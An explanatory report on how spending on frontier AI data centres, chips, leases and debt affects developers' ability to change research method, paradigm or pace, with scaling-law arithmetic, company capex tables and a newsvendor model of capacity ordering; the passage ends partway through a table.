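# How investment in frontier AI infrastructure shapes and limits changes of research direction

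## What is being built, who pays for it, and what a change of course means

Frontier AI infrastructure consists of the data centres, power equipment, networks and specialised chips that companies use to train and run the most capable AI systems. The companies that train these systems, called developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers get much of their processing capacity, or compute, from cloud providers, a small group of very large firms that own or lease data centres and rent out the machines inside them. Google is both a developer and a cloud provider.

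The spending is based largely on the expectation that AI systems will keep improving as developers use more compute. If that expectation proves wrong, or the systems turn out to be too dangerous to develop at the present speed, a developer might want to change course. The chips, leases and debts that it and its suppliers had already taken on could make that harder. How much harder depends on what the money bought, who owes it, and what sort of change the developer wants to make.

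### Inside a frontier data centre

The most expensive things in the building are the chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple multiplications in parallel. These multiplications make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Each server holds several GPUs, and fast network links join the servers so that thousands of chips can work on one job. The site also has transformers, backup power and equipment to cool the chips, which turn nearly all their electricity into heat. The industry measures a site by the power it can draw, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Oracle (2026), a cloud provider, reported adding 850 megawatts of capacity in a single quarter and delivering more than 300,000 GPUs to AI customers since the previous quarter.

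The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, a program feeds data to a model, measures the model's error, and adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to reduce that error, repeating this for weeks or months. The chips must keep exchanging their adjustments, so developers want many of them close together. Inference is running a trained model to answer requests. A single request needs few chips, and a provider can spread requests over many sites. The cost of inference grows with use, whereas the cost of a training run doesn't depend on how many customers later use the model. Amazon (2026) reported that the volume of text passing through Bedrock, its inference service, had grown nearly seventeenfold in a year. According to *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly tally of the industry's spending (Fitzgerald, 2026), Meta's managers told investors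 in October that their Muse model takes a great deal of compute to run and that they expect to make it over ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

Training and inference are less distinct than they used to be. Developers now train models to reason by having them attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed, and producing those attempts is inference. The same GPU can usually do either job, so a developer that pauses training can still use its chips for inference if customers want the output.

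A one-gigawatt campus due for completion in 2026 costs around $45 billion, including chips, and takes one to two years to build. This is a rough outside estimate made while such campuses were still under construction. Company accounts are a better guide to how the spending is divided. Alphabet, Google's parent, told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking and 35% on data centres. In July, S&P Global (2026) described Alphabet's plan for the year as about 60% for servers and 40% for data centres and networking together. If the mix didn't change between the two statements, networking accounts for about 5%, and the $45 billion divides roughly as follows.

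| Part of the campus | Share | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and the servers that hold them | 60% | $27 billion |
| Networking | 5% | $2 billion |
| Land, power equipment, cooling and building | 35% | $16 billion |

The networking estimate is weak because five points is barely more than the rounding error in the two figures used to calculate it. Alphabet also reports a single figure for data centres, which doesn't separate land and power from the building. It designs many of its own chips, which probably makes its servers cheaper than those of a firm that buys from Nvidia, the dominant supplier of GPUs. In outside estimates for larger campuses, compute hardware is closer to 70% of the total. Microsoft's capital spending was more evenly split a year earlier. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analysis firm, reported that about half went on processors and the rest on assets meant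 to last 15 years or more, including long leases on large sites.

These parts have different useful lives. Alphabet uses six years for its servers and networking equipment and seven to 40 years for its data centres. A building that opens this year could house several generations of chips.

### Who pays whom

Data centres and chips are capital expenditure, or spending on assets that last for years. A company pays for them while the site is being built but deducts the cost from its profits gradually, as depreciation. TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Meta, ricavi in crescita e cassa negativa* (2026) uses this difference in timing to explain how a profitable company can run short of cash while it expands. Meta made an operating profit of $12.99 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its operations brought in $32.79 billion in cash, but its capital spending took $34.91 billion, leaving a shortfall of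 $2.12 billion for the quarter.

In the simplest case, a developer gets money from people and firms that pay to use its model and from investors who buy its shares. The developer rents compute from a cloud provider, which pays chip makers, construction firms and electricity suppliers. Oracle is one such provider, and Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Soars 7% After-Hours* lists OpenAI among its customers.

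In practice, the roles of builder, customer and investor often overlap. Amazon rents out compute, sells access to Anthropic's models through Bedrock and owns a stake in Anthropic, on which it booked $9.5 billion of gains in the third quarter of 2025. Meta builds data centres for itself and has signed a new agreement to use Amazon's as well. Alphabet is short of capacity and has been renting from other cloud companies at higher cost. Some of Oracle's customers pay in advance or bring their own hardware, and so carry part of the risk that would otherwise fall on Oracle. Customers' prepayments covered about $11.36 billion of the $28.5 billion that Oracle spent in its latest quarter, according to CNA's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears*.

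A company that doesn't want to own all of a site can rent it from a landlord. Meta has committed to fund 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the facilities starting in 2028 for one and 2029 for the other. The arrangement spreads out Meta's payments but commits the company for years.

Lenders have become much more important. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle added about $350 billion of debt in five years, doubling what they owed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tech piles on $350 billion in debt*, a Bloomberg report from July 2026. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the same five issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, but the Italian regional outlet gives no source for the figure. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации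 из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of *Financial Times* coverage, reports that Meta has announced plans to issue $95 billion of securities with backing from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which would mean that chip makers were helping a customer pay for chips.

Shareholders pay too. Oracle sold $20 billion of new stock in one quarter. Alphabet and Meta spent more than $66 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026).

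### How large the spending is

In the latest combined figures, from November 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier (PYMNTS Intelligence, *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, 2026). The latest quarter's spending was $31.8 billion more than the cash their operations generated, and only Microsoft generated enough to cover its own spending.

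The figures for individual companies come close to this. In the table below, free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital spending. Oracle's quarter ended in August and the others' in September.

| Company | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion |
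| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Oracle | $28.5 billion | −$5.4 billion |
| Sum | $235.8 billion | −$31.5 billion |

The shortfall is within $0.3 billion of PYMNTS Intelligence's figure. The spending total is about $5 billion higher, most likely because Microsoft and Meta include some finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases on credit) in their headline numbers.

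The choice of what to count also affects the growth rate. Fitzgerald includes finance leases and leaves out Oracle, and finds that the other four companies spent just over $210 billion, up 84% on the year. Purchases by all five companies more than doubled, but the largest four's combined total of purchases and finance leases did not quite double.

Those four expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 as a whole. The range came down slightly in October because Microsoft lowered its own forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that outside suppliers had been late in delivering capacity and that Microsoft's finance chief still saw more demand than supply. Amazon and Alphabet both say they will spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars from the four is likely. However, in a Bank of America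 survey cited by PYMNTS Intelligence, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the large cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

None of these totals measures AI spending exactly. Amazon's planned $220 billion for 2026 also pays for robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon's cloud division accounted for about two-thirds of the company's third-quarter spending. The five-company total misses some AI spending because it omits SpaceX, whose AI arm trains the Grok models and which plans to invest $88.1 billion this year. It also omits purchases and leases that companies have promised but not yet paid for.

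### Three changes of course

People who say the industry could or could not "change direction" often mean different things, and evidence for one kind of change may be irrelevant to another.

A change of method is a new training technique or architecture that still runs on existing hardware. The clearest recent case is the turn to reasoning models. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, followed within months with R1, and the other leading developers also adopted the technique, using the kinds of chips they already had.

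A change of paradigm is a larger shift, to a kind of AI that does not rely on large neural networks trained with very large compute, or that needs different hardware. A hypothetical example is a developer that gives up large language models for systems that learn from a handful of examples by searching for short, checkable programs, and that run mostly on ordinary processors. The nearest historical parallel went in the opposite direction. After a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in 2012, computer vision researchers abandoned hand-designed features for neural networks, and moved their work onto GPUs to do so.

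A change of pace means training or deploying more slowly, or pausing, without changing the method. The Future of Life Institute called for such a change in a March 2023 open letter, which proposed a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Microsoft's late deliveries in 2026 do not count, because the company was trying to go faster.

Whether an obligation hinders a given change depends on what the obligation requires. A bond requires only payment. Alphabet owes its bondholders the same interest whether it trains its next model with a new recipe or the old one, so the debt does not discourage a change of method. The debt can discourage a long pause, though, if the pause would hold back the revenue that was meant to cover the interest.

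GPUs pose a different problem. They can run any method that consists mainly of the arithmetic they are good at, but they could lose much of their value if the field moved to methods that did not need them. During a pause in training, their owner can use them for inference or rent them out. ChannelNews' *Oracle : croissance de 30% au premier trimestre* reports the company's claim that customers renewed, or Oracle resold, every GPU contract that came up for renewal, at prices 20% higher on average. That claim comes from a seller and describes a market in shortage. If several developers paused together, or the paradigm changed, many owners would be looking for new customers just as demand fell.

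Buildings and grid connections are more adaptable because they can serve almost any computer, and they might keep much of their value under a new paradigm if it still needed a lot of electricity. But Meta will owe rent on them in 2029 regardless of how, or how fast, it is training its models by then.

Debt can also hinder a change of direction less directly, by using up money a company would need to pay for the change. The Los Angeles Times cites Intel as a warning. The chip maker borrowed to fund acquisitions, payouts to investors and new factories, failed to produce competitive AI chips, and ended up needing rescue money from the US government and Nvidia. The parallel is imperfect because Intel also made a bad choice of manufacturing technology, which may have done more harm than the debt. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted in the same article, thinks the large cloud companies are nowhere near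 that position and would begin to worry if they were borrowing ten times as much.

The firm that decides on a change may not be the one that bears its cost. A developer that rents its compute can abandon a method, or even a paradigm, and leave the cloud provider with the chips once the contract ends. When customers prepay or supply the hardware themselves, as some of Oracle's now do, they bear more of that loss.

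## How the scaling hypothesis is turned into a case for spending

Technology companies often cite "scaling laws" to explain why they keep buying chips. The Straits Times' *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (2026) lists them as a reason the spending continues, even though Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 13% after its third-quarter results. The phrase tends to cover three claims that need different evidence.

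A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that relates a model's error to the compute, data and parameters used to train it. The scaling hypothesis is a forecast that adding compute to broadly current methods will keep producing much more capable systems. Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) was an early statement of it, written in response to GPT-3. The commercial claim is that customers will pay enough for those systems to cover the cost of building them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made that claim in 2019 with almost no support. According to R&D World's *AI's Spinal Tap moment* (2026), he told investors that OpenAI had no plans for revenue, and that once it had built a generally intelligent system it would ask the system how to earn them a return.

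In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) describe a weak version of the hypothesis, in which error falls as a power law of compute, and a strong version, in which new abilities unexpectedly appear as error falls. Investors are mostly counting on the strong version. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that researchers could prove the weak version wrong but not the strong one, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when.

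### The formula and what tenfold compute buys

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models, with between 70 million and more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

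L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. The constants A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The two penalties together are the reducible error, the only part of the loss that more compute can remove.

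Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade a larger model (N) against more text (D). Hoffmann and colleagues solved for the best split. As the budget C grows, N should grow in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). Both penalties then shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this exponent is about −0.154. Ten to the power of −0.154 is 0.70, so ten times the compute, used optimally, cuts the reducible error by about 30%.

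The total loss falls proportionally much less than the reducible error. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the published fit, a training run with that compute budget has a reducible error of about 0.22 and a total loss of 1.92. Ten times the compute would lower these to about 0.16 and 1.85.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later found that the published numbers didn't fit the data well. They recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper and refitted the same formula. Part of the problem came from rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The rest came from the fitting program, which stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. The corrected fit implies a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which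 is what Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla. Their published formula implied about 70.

| | Published fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent on parameters, α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Exponent on data, β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Cut in reducible error from tenfold compute | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve reducible error | about 90-fold | about 50-fold |

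The last two rows follow from the exponents. The corrected curve is steeper, but it also has a higher floor, so there is less error left to remove. Increasing compute tenfold from Chinchilla's budget lowers the reducible error from about 0.16 to 0.10. On both curves, error falls at a regular rate as compute grows, but the improvement is expensive.

### Reinforcement learning and compute at answer time

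Hoffmann's formula covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models such as o1. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out whether this kind of training is equally predictable. A success rate can't go above 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

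R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the share of held-out problems that the model solves after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling on R, C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. (A and B are not the constants in Hoffmann's formula.) If B is 1, a run with ten times C_mid achieves 91% of the possible gain and a run with a hundred times C_mid achieves 99%, so the second tenfold increase adds only about 8 percentage points.

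Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and closely predicted the result at 100,000. They also found that the ceiling depends on the training recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, which no amount of compute would have done under the old recipe. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports reliable predictions in mathematics up to twice the compute used for the fit, but more variable ones in coding and planning. Most runs with limited compute end well before the plateau, where a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as the S-curve, so a firm with only those results can't tell how close the ceiling is.

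A model can also use more compute after training, by reasoning for longer or by making several attempts. When OpenAI released o1, it published plots showing that accuracy on a mathematics exam rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the compute used for each answer. If a model solves a problem one time in ten and its attempts are independent, ten attempts include a correct answer 65% of the time and thirty attempts 96%. The user still needs a way to recognise the correct answer.

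Capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 finding in *AI scaling*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry.

### Altman's logarithm

Altman made the investment case much more fully in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He first claims that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", mainly training compute, data and inference compute.

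If intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, each equal step in intelligence requires multiplying resources by the same factor. If that factor is ten, a developer that has spent $1 billion to reach its present level would need to bring its total spending to $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion to reach the next three, with each step costing nine times as much as everything spent before it.

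Altman's second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. As evidence, he cites the price per token, which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He expects lower prices to lead to much more use. But these prices are for levels of AI that somebody has already reached, and a firm that wants to reach the next level first still faces rising costs.

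His case for spending therefore depends on the third observation. The website AI for Less Suffering quotes him as saying that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", and that he therefore sees "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

Whether spending can continue depends on how much value each step in intelligence adds, because each step costs ten times as much as the last. If each step added the same amount of value, investors would soon stop. If each step multiplied the value by five, they would take longer to stop, but cost would still overtake value. Spending can continue indefinitely only if each step multiplies the value by ten or more. Super-exponential growth would eventually meet that condition, since the multiple itself keeps rising. Many measured curves support Altman's first observation, at least as a rough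 description. His third, that value does grow super-exponentially, is a conjecture about the economy, and nobody has measured the multiple.

### Five premises

Spelled out in full, the argument for building has five premises:

1. Error falls predictably as developers add compute.
2. Lower error brings useful capability.
3. Capability brings revenue.
4. The firm that spends the money captures that revenue.
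5. The revenue arrives before the hardware loses its value.

Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* (2026) similarly describes the American boom as a bet that capabilities will keep growing exponentially and become valuable enough to repay the investment. The argument for spending works only if all five premises hold. Someone who gave each premise a four-in-five chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would put the chance of all five holding at about one in three. The investment could still be a good bet if the payoff were large enough, which is another reason Altman's third observation matters so much.

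The evidence for premise 1 is good over the ranges researchers have tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the relationship has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but warns that it is a regularity and could break down beyond current experience. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a direct test in which researchers fitted a curve to small runs and then trained a model with eight times the compute of the largest of them. The model's loss was slightly below the prediction.

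Longer extrapolations are less reliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the small and large runs widened. This matters for construction because a data centre has to suit training runs that nobody has tried yet. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a site planned two years ahead has to suit runs that use about 25 times as much compute as today's.

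Hoffmann and colleagues' formula also rests on the assumption that developers would have more fresh text than they could train their models on. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) derives that if the stock of text is fixed, the best model size levels off as compute grows, because a larger model begins to overfit (to learn accidents of its training text that don't carry over to new text). Premise 1 therefore depends on a growing supply of useful data as well as chips. Developers can partly supply that data themselves with synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but the returns from those methods follow their own scaling curves.

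Premise 2 is harder to test because usefulness has no agreed unit, but in late 2024 the premise appeared to be failing. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* relayed accounts from OpenAI employees that Orion, the company's next large model, had improved on its predecessor by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some doubted that it was any better at coding. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 and later discontinued it. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that the model's technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws, so premise 1 held even though the product disappointed.

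Overall capability kept improving, however, so it was wrong to take the Orion reports as evidence that progress had stalled in general. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the best model went from 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) and 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026). The top score rose about 10 points a year in the first period and 16 in the second.

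The index can't show how much of the rise came from compute, because developers changed their methods while they were adding it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models a combined score of this kind as a straight line against the logarithm of training compute, as Altman does, with better algorithms raising the whole line. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind, says that pretraining once made up 90–99% of training compute and was a reasonable guide to capability. It has become a worse guide as developers have turned to synthetic data, reasoning training and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one.

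A single benchmark can also understate progress. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that each further tenfold increase in compute raises scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by only one or two percentage points. The fitted curve flattens near 95%, so gains near the top have to be small whatever the models are learning. A rise from 90% to 92% also removes a fifth of the remaining mistakes, which may matter a great deal to a customer who has to check every answer. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that they could use cheaper models to predict the most expensive model's results on tasks such as solving mathematical problems. This supports a weaker form of premise 2, that developers can forecast scores on tests they already have.

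### Hooker's objection and the reply from efficiency

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, rejects the technical half of the argument. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing rapidly. She had already questioned whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which concerns laws that regulate models by training compute.

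Hooker's main evidence is that small models now outperform much larger ones. Dubach relays her examples in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Hooker also plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. According to origo, another account of the essay, the data show a surge since early 2023 in models under 13 billion parameters that outscore much larger ones.

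Hooker attributes much of the progress to techniques that add little training compute. These include fine-tuning on instructions, distillation, training on human preferences, prompting a model to reason step by step, and letting it retrieve documents. She adds that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss. Many abilities improve irregularly with scale, and researchers have too few large models to draw firm statistical conclusions about these abilities. She expects future gains to come from compute used when a model answers, from synthetic data that developers can shape to their needs, and from better ways for people to work with the systems.

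If she is right, a firm that builds a data centre to train a giant model may soon see a much smaller model match it. She also has money at stake, since her start-up, Adaption Labs, raised a $50 million seed round (Fortune, 2026) to build models that learn continuously without expensive retraining. Altman has a larger stake in the opposite conclusion, so her stake is no reason to prefer his view.

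Part of Hooker's evidence is weaker than it appears because it compares parameter counts rather than compute. Chinchilla outperformed Megatron-Turing NLG, a model more than seven times its size, because its developers had followed a scaling law and trained it on far more text. Llama-3 8B similarly outperformed Falcon 180B after Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the 6ND rule, Falcon was 22 times larger but used only about five times as much compute. That is still a real gain in efficiency for Llama-3 and supports Hooker, though much less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

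The quality of small models may also depend on large ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains that developers train small models for longer than Hoffmann's formula recommends because such models are cheap to run. Developers also distil small models from larger ones, which have to be trained first.

The more general reply is that gains from efficiency and scale multiply. An algorithm that needs half the compute for a given result doubles what each chip can do, so the chips' owner can reach the same result at half the cost or a better one with the same chips. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (90% interval: 2 to 22 months), a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. On the corrected Chinchilla curve, that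 gain would cut the reducible error by 17% a year with no additional compute. Fivefold growth in compute would cut it by 25% with no better algorithms, and the two together by 38%.

This calculation assumes that a new algorithm helps small and large runs equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence against this. They removed recent innovations from a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the innovations had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

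When the researchers extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the move to transformers and the rebalancing that Hoffmann's law recommends accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both changes improve efficiency more in larger runs. The researchers weren't responding to Hooker, but their result weakens her contrast between clever ideas and raw compute, since the most important ideas brought little benefit without the compute. However, the extrapolation is very long, because their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters.

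*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses this finding to model an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. If compute stopped growing, capability would eventually stagnate. The paper also offers an explanation more favourable to Hooker. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were working at large scale. In that case, the spending helped produce the pattern that is now used to justify more spending, and a field with less compute might have found other ideas.

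Hooker is right that a model's size is a poor guide to its quality and that a scaling law for loss isn't enough to predict a model's skills, but she has not shown that compute is ceasing to matter. The gains she hopes for from using compute when a model answers would also require many chips, so the data centres could still be full even if she is right about training.

### From capability to profit

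The evidence for premise 3 became much stronger during 2026. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. Axios, also citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion in September. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) concludes that AI revenue has grown faster than investment, and that the case for a bubble looks weaker than a year earlier.

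Revenue can grow as fast as spending in percentage terms while the gap in dollars widens. The two developers have combined revenue of about $135 billion a year, while the five largest builders were spending at a rate of more than $900 billion a year in the third quarter. This comparison is unfair to the builders, because chips last for several years and cloud companies have many other customers. But current revenue would not support the current rate of building, and the case for spending depends on several more years of rapid growth.

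Customers seem to want more compute as models improve. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, gave an example at a June 2026 event described in Kantrowitz (2026), *AI Budget Increases, Fable’s Potential, AI’s Cyber Frontier*. Box's first AI feature used 5,000 to 20,000 tokens on a task, and its latest agents might use one to five million. Levie said that companies' demand was growing faster than efficiency. This answers the worry that cheaper AI will mean less spending, at least for now. But Box will keep buying tokens at that rate only if its own customers pay for the results.

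*The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) reports a view among technology leaders that the firms with the most computing power will build the most advanced systems and capture the largest share of the profit. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at an event Kantrowitz describes that OpenAI expects to set itself apart partly by the compute it accumulates.

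*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues the opposite, that diminishing returns will let developers with small budgets catch up. The corrected Chinchilla curve shows how this could happen. A leader with ten times Chinchilla's compute has a loss about 0.05 lower than a rival with exactly Chinchilla's. If both multiply their compute by ten, the gap shrinks to about 0.035, and after another tenfold increase to about 0.023. If capability instead rises with the logarithm of compute, as in Altman's first observation, these increases leave the leader just as far ahead. Whether the leader's advantage lasts therefore depends on whether what customers pay for improves in line with loss or with the logarithm of compute, and current evidence doesn't settle which.

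Secrecy could also help the leader. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) allows that a frontier company might slow its rivals by keeping its innovations from spreading, but argues that they catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared. The leader can still make a great deal of money before then. By Altman's figures, though, the price of any given level of capability falls tenfold a year, so the leader earns a premium only while it is ahead.

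The profit may also go to a different firm from the one that took the risk. A cloud provider can build the site while most of the gain goes to a developer, its customers or a chip maker. Railway investors in the nineteenth century and internet investors in the 1990s overspent on infrastructure that society later used, and many never got their money back. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026) cites the financial historian John Turner, who calls some such episodes "useful bubbles". AI could be as valuable as Altman expects and still be a bad investment for some of the companies building it.

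Premise 5 sets a deadline. Heffernan also cites Epoch AI's estimate that buyers of AI chips have got about 49% more computing for their money each year since 2023. If that continues, a chip bought in 2026 will compete in 2029 with chips that provide 3.3 times as much computing for the same money. Oracle's renewals at higher prices suggest that owners of older chips can still earn well while compute is scarce, but how long chips keep their value is disputed.

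Negative cash flow is weak evidence on this point. Suppose that every dollar of spending returns 40 cents in each of the next three years, a total of $1.20, and that a company doubles its spending annually from $100 million. In the fourth year it spends $800 million and takes in $280 million, a shortfall of $520 million, even though every investment makes a profit. A company whose chips never repaid their cost would show a similar shortfall, so outsiders can't tell the two apart while spending is growing this fast. An analyst quoted by Mint complained that Alphabet was asking investors "to underwrite a spending program before its return is visible".

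The returns will stay hard to see for some time because most of the equipment is new. The five companies spent about $560 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice what they spent in all of 2024. Very few of their AI chips have reached a fourth year of service, so there is little record of what a large cluster earns at that age.

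## Why firms build before the demand is certain

Firms order chips before demand is certain because capacity arrives long after the order. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the delay at a year or two in a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. New power infrastructure takes three to five years, according to Eiswert's January 2026 article for the investment firm T. Rowe Price, *Why the AI capex cycle is built to persist*. A firm that wants compute in 2028 therefore has to order much of it in 2026 or 2027, when it can only guess how much its customers will use.

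Anthropic's S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, suggests how uncertain that guess is. About 80% of the company's revenue comes from usage-based fees, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). At the end of September 2026, customers had contracted for a total of $13.8 billion in future revenue, according to Sacra's analyst profile *Anthropic*. Anthropic's own purchase and lease commitments came to $69.8 billion for the next 12 months alone.

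### How much capacity to order

Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's copies before knowing how many people will want one. Suppose that a unit of capacity costs c, brings in r if customers use it, and can be resold for s if they don't. If demand is high enough to use one more unit, the firm gains r − c by having ordered it. If demand is too low, the firm loses c − s. It should keep adding units until the expected gain from the next one equals the expected loss. Let F be the probability that demand falls short of the capacity ordered. Then:

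(1 − F)(r − c) = F(c − s)

F = (r − c) / (r − s)

The firm should order enough to cover demand up to that percentile of its forecast. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Setting r = 2.08, c = 1 and s = 0 gives 1.08/2.08, or the 52nd percentile. A firm that followed this rule would have idle capacity slightly more than half the time, even though it ordered the right amount given what it knew.

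A resale value of zero is pessimistic, but some people think it is about right. In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Kshirsagar puts the useful life of an AI chip at one to three years and expects two-year-old chips to be almost worthless after a bust. If the firm could recover half its cost, the answer would rise to the 68th percentile.

Running short may also cost a developer more than the missed sale. Customers may move to a rival and stay there, which leaves the developer less money to train its next model. If each unit of unmet demand carries an extra penalty of 2, adding 2 to both the top and bottom of the fraction gives 3.08/4.08, or the 75th percentile.

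These percentiles matter most when the forecast is very uncertain. The last column below is for a firm whose demand forecast is lognormal, with a median of 10 gigawatts and about a two-in-three chance that demand will be between 5 and 20 gigawatts.

| Assumptions | Percentile | Order |
|---|---|---|
| r = 2.08, surplus worthless | 52nd | 10.3 GW |
| r = 2.08, surplus recovers half its cost | 68th | 13.9 GW |
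| r = 2.08, surplus worthless, penalty of 2 | 75th | 16.1 GW |
| r = 1.72, surplus worthless | 42nd | 8.7 GW |

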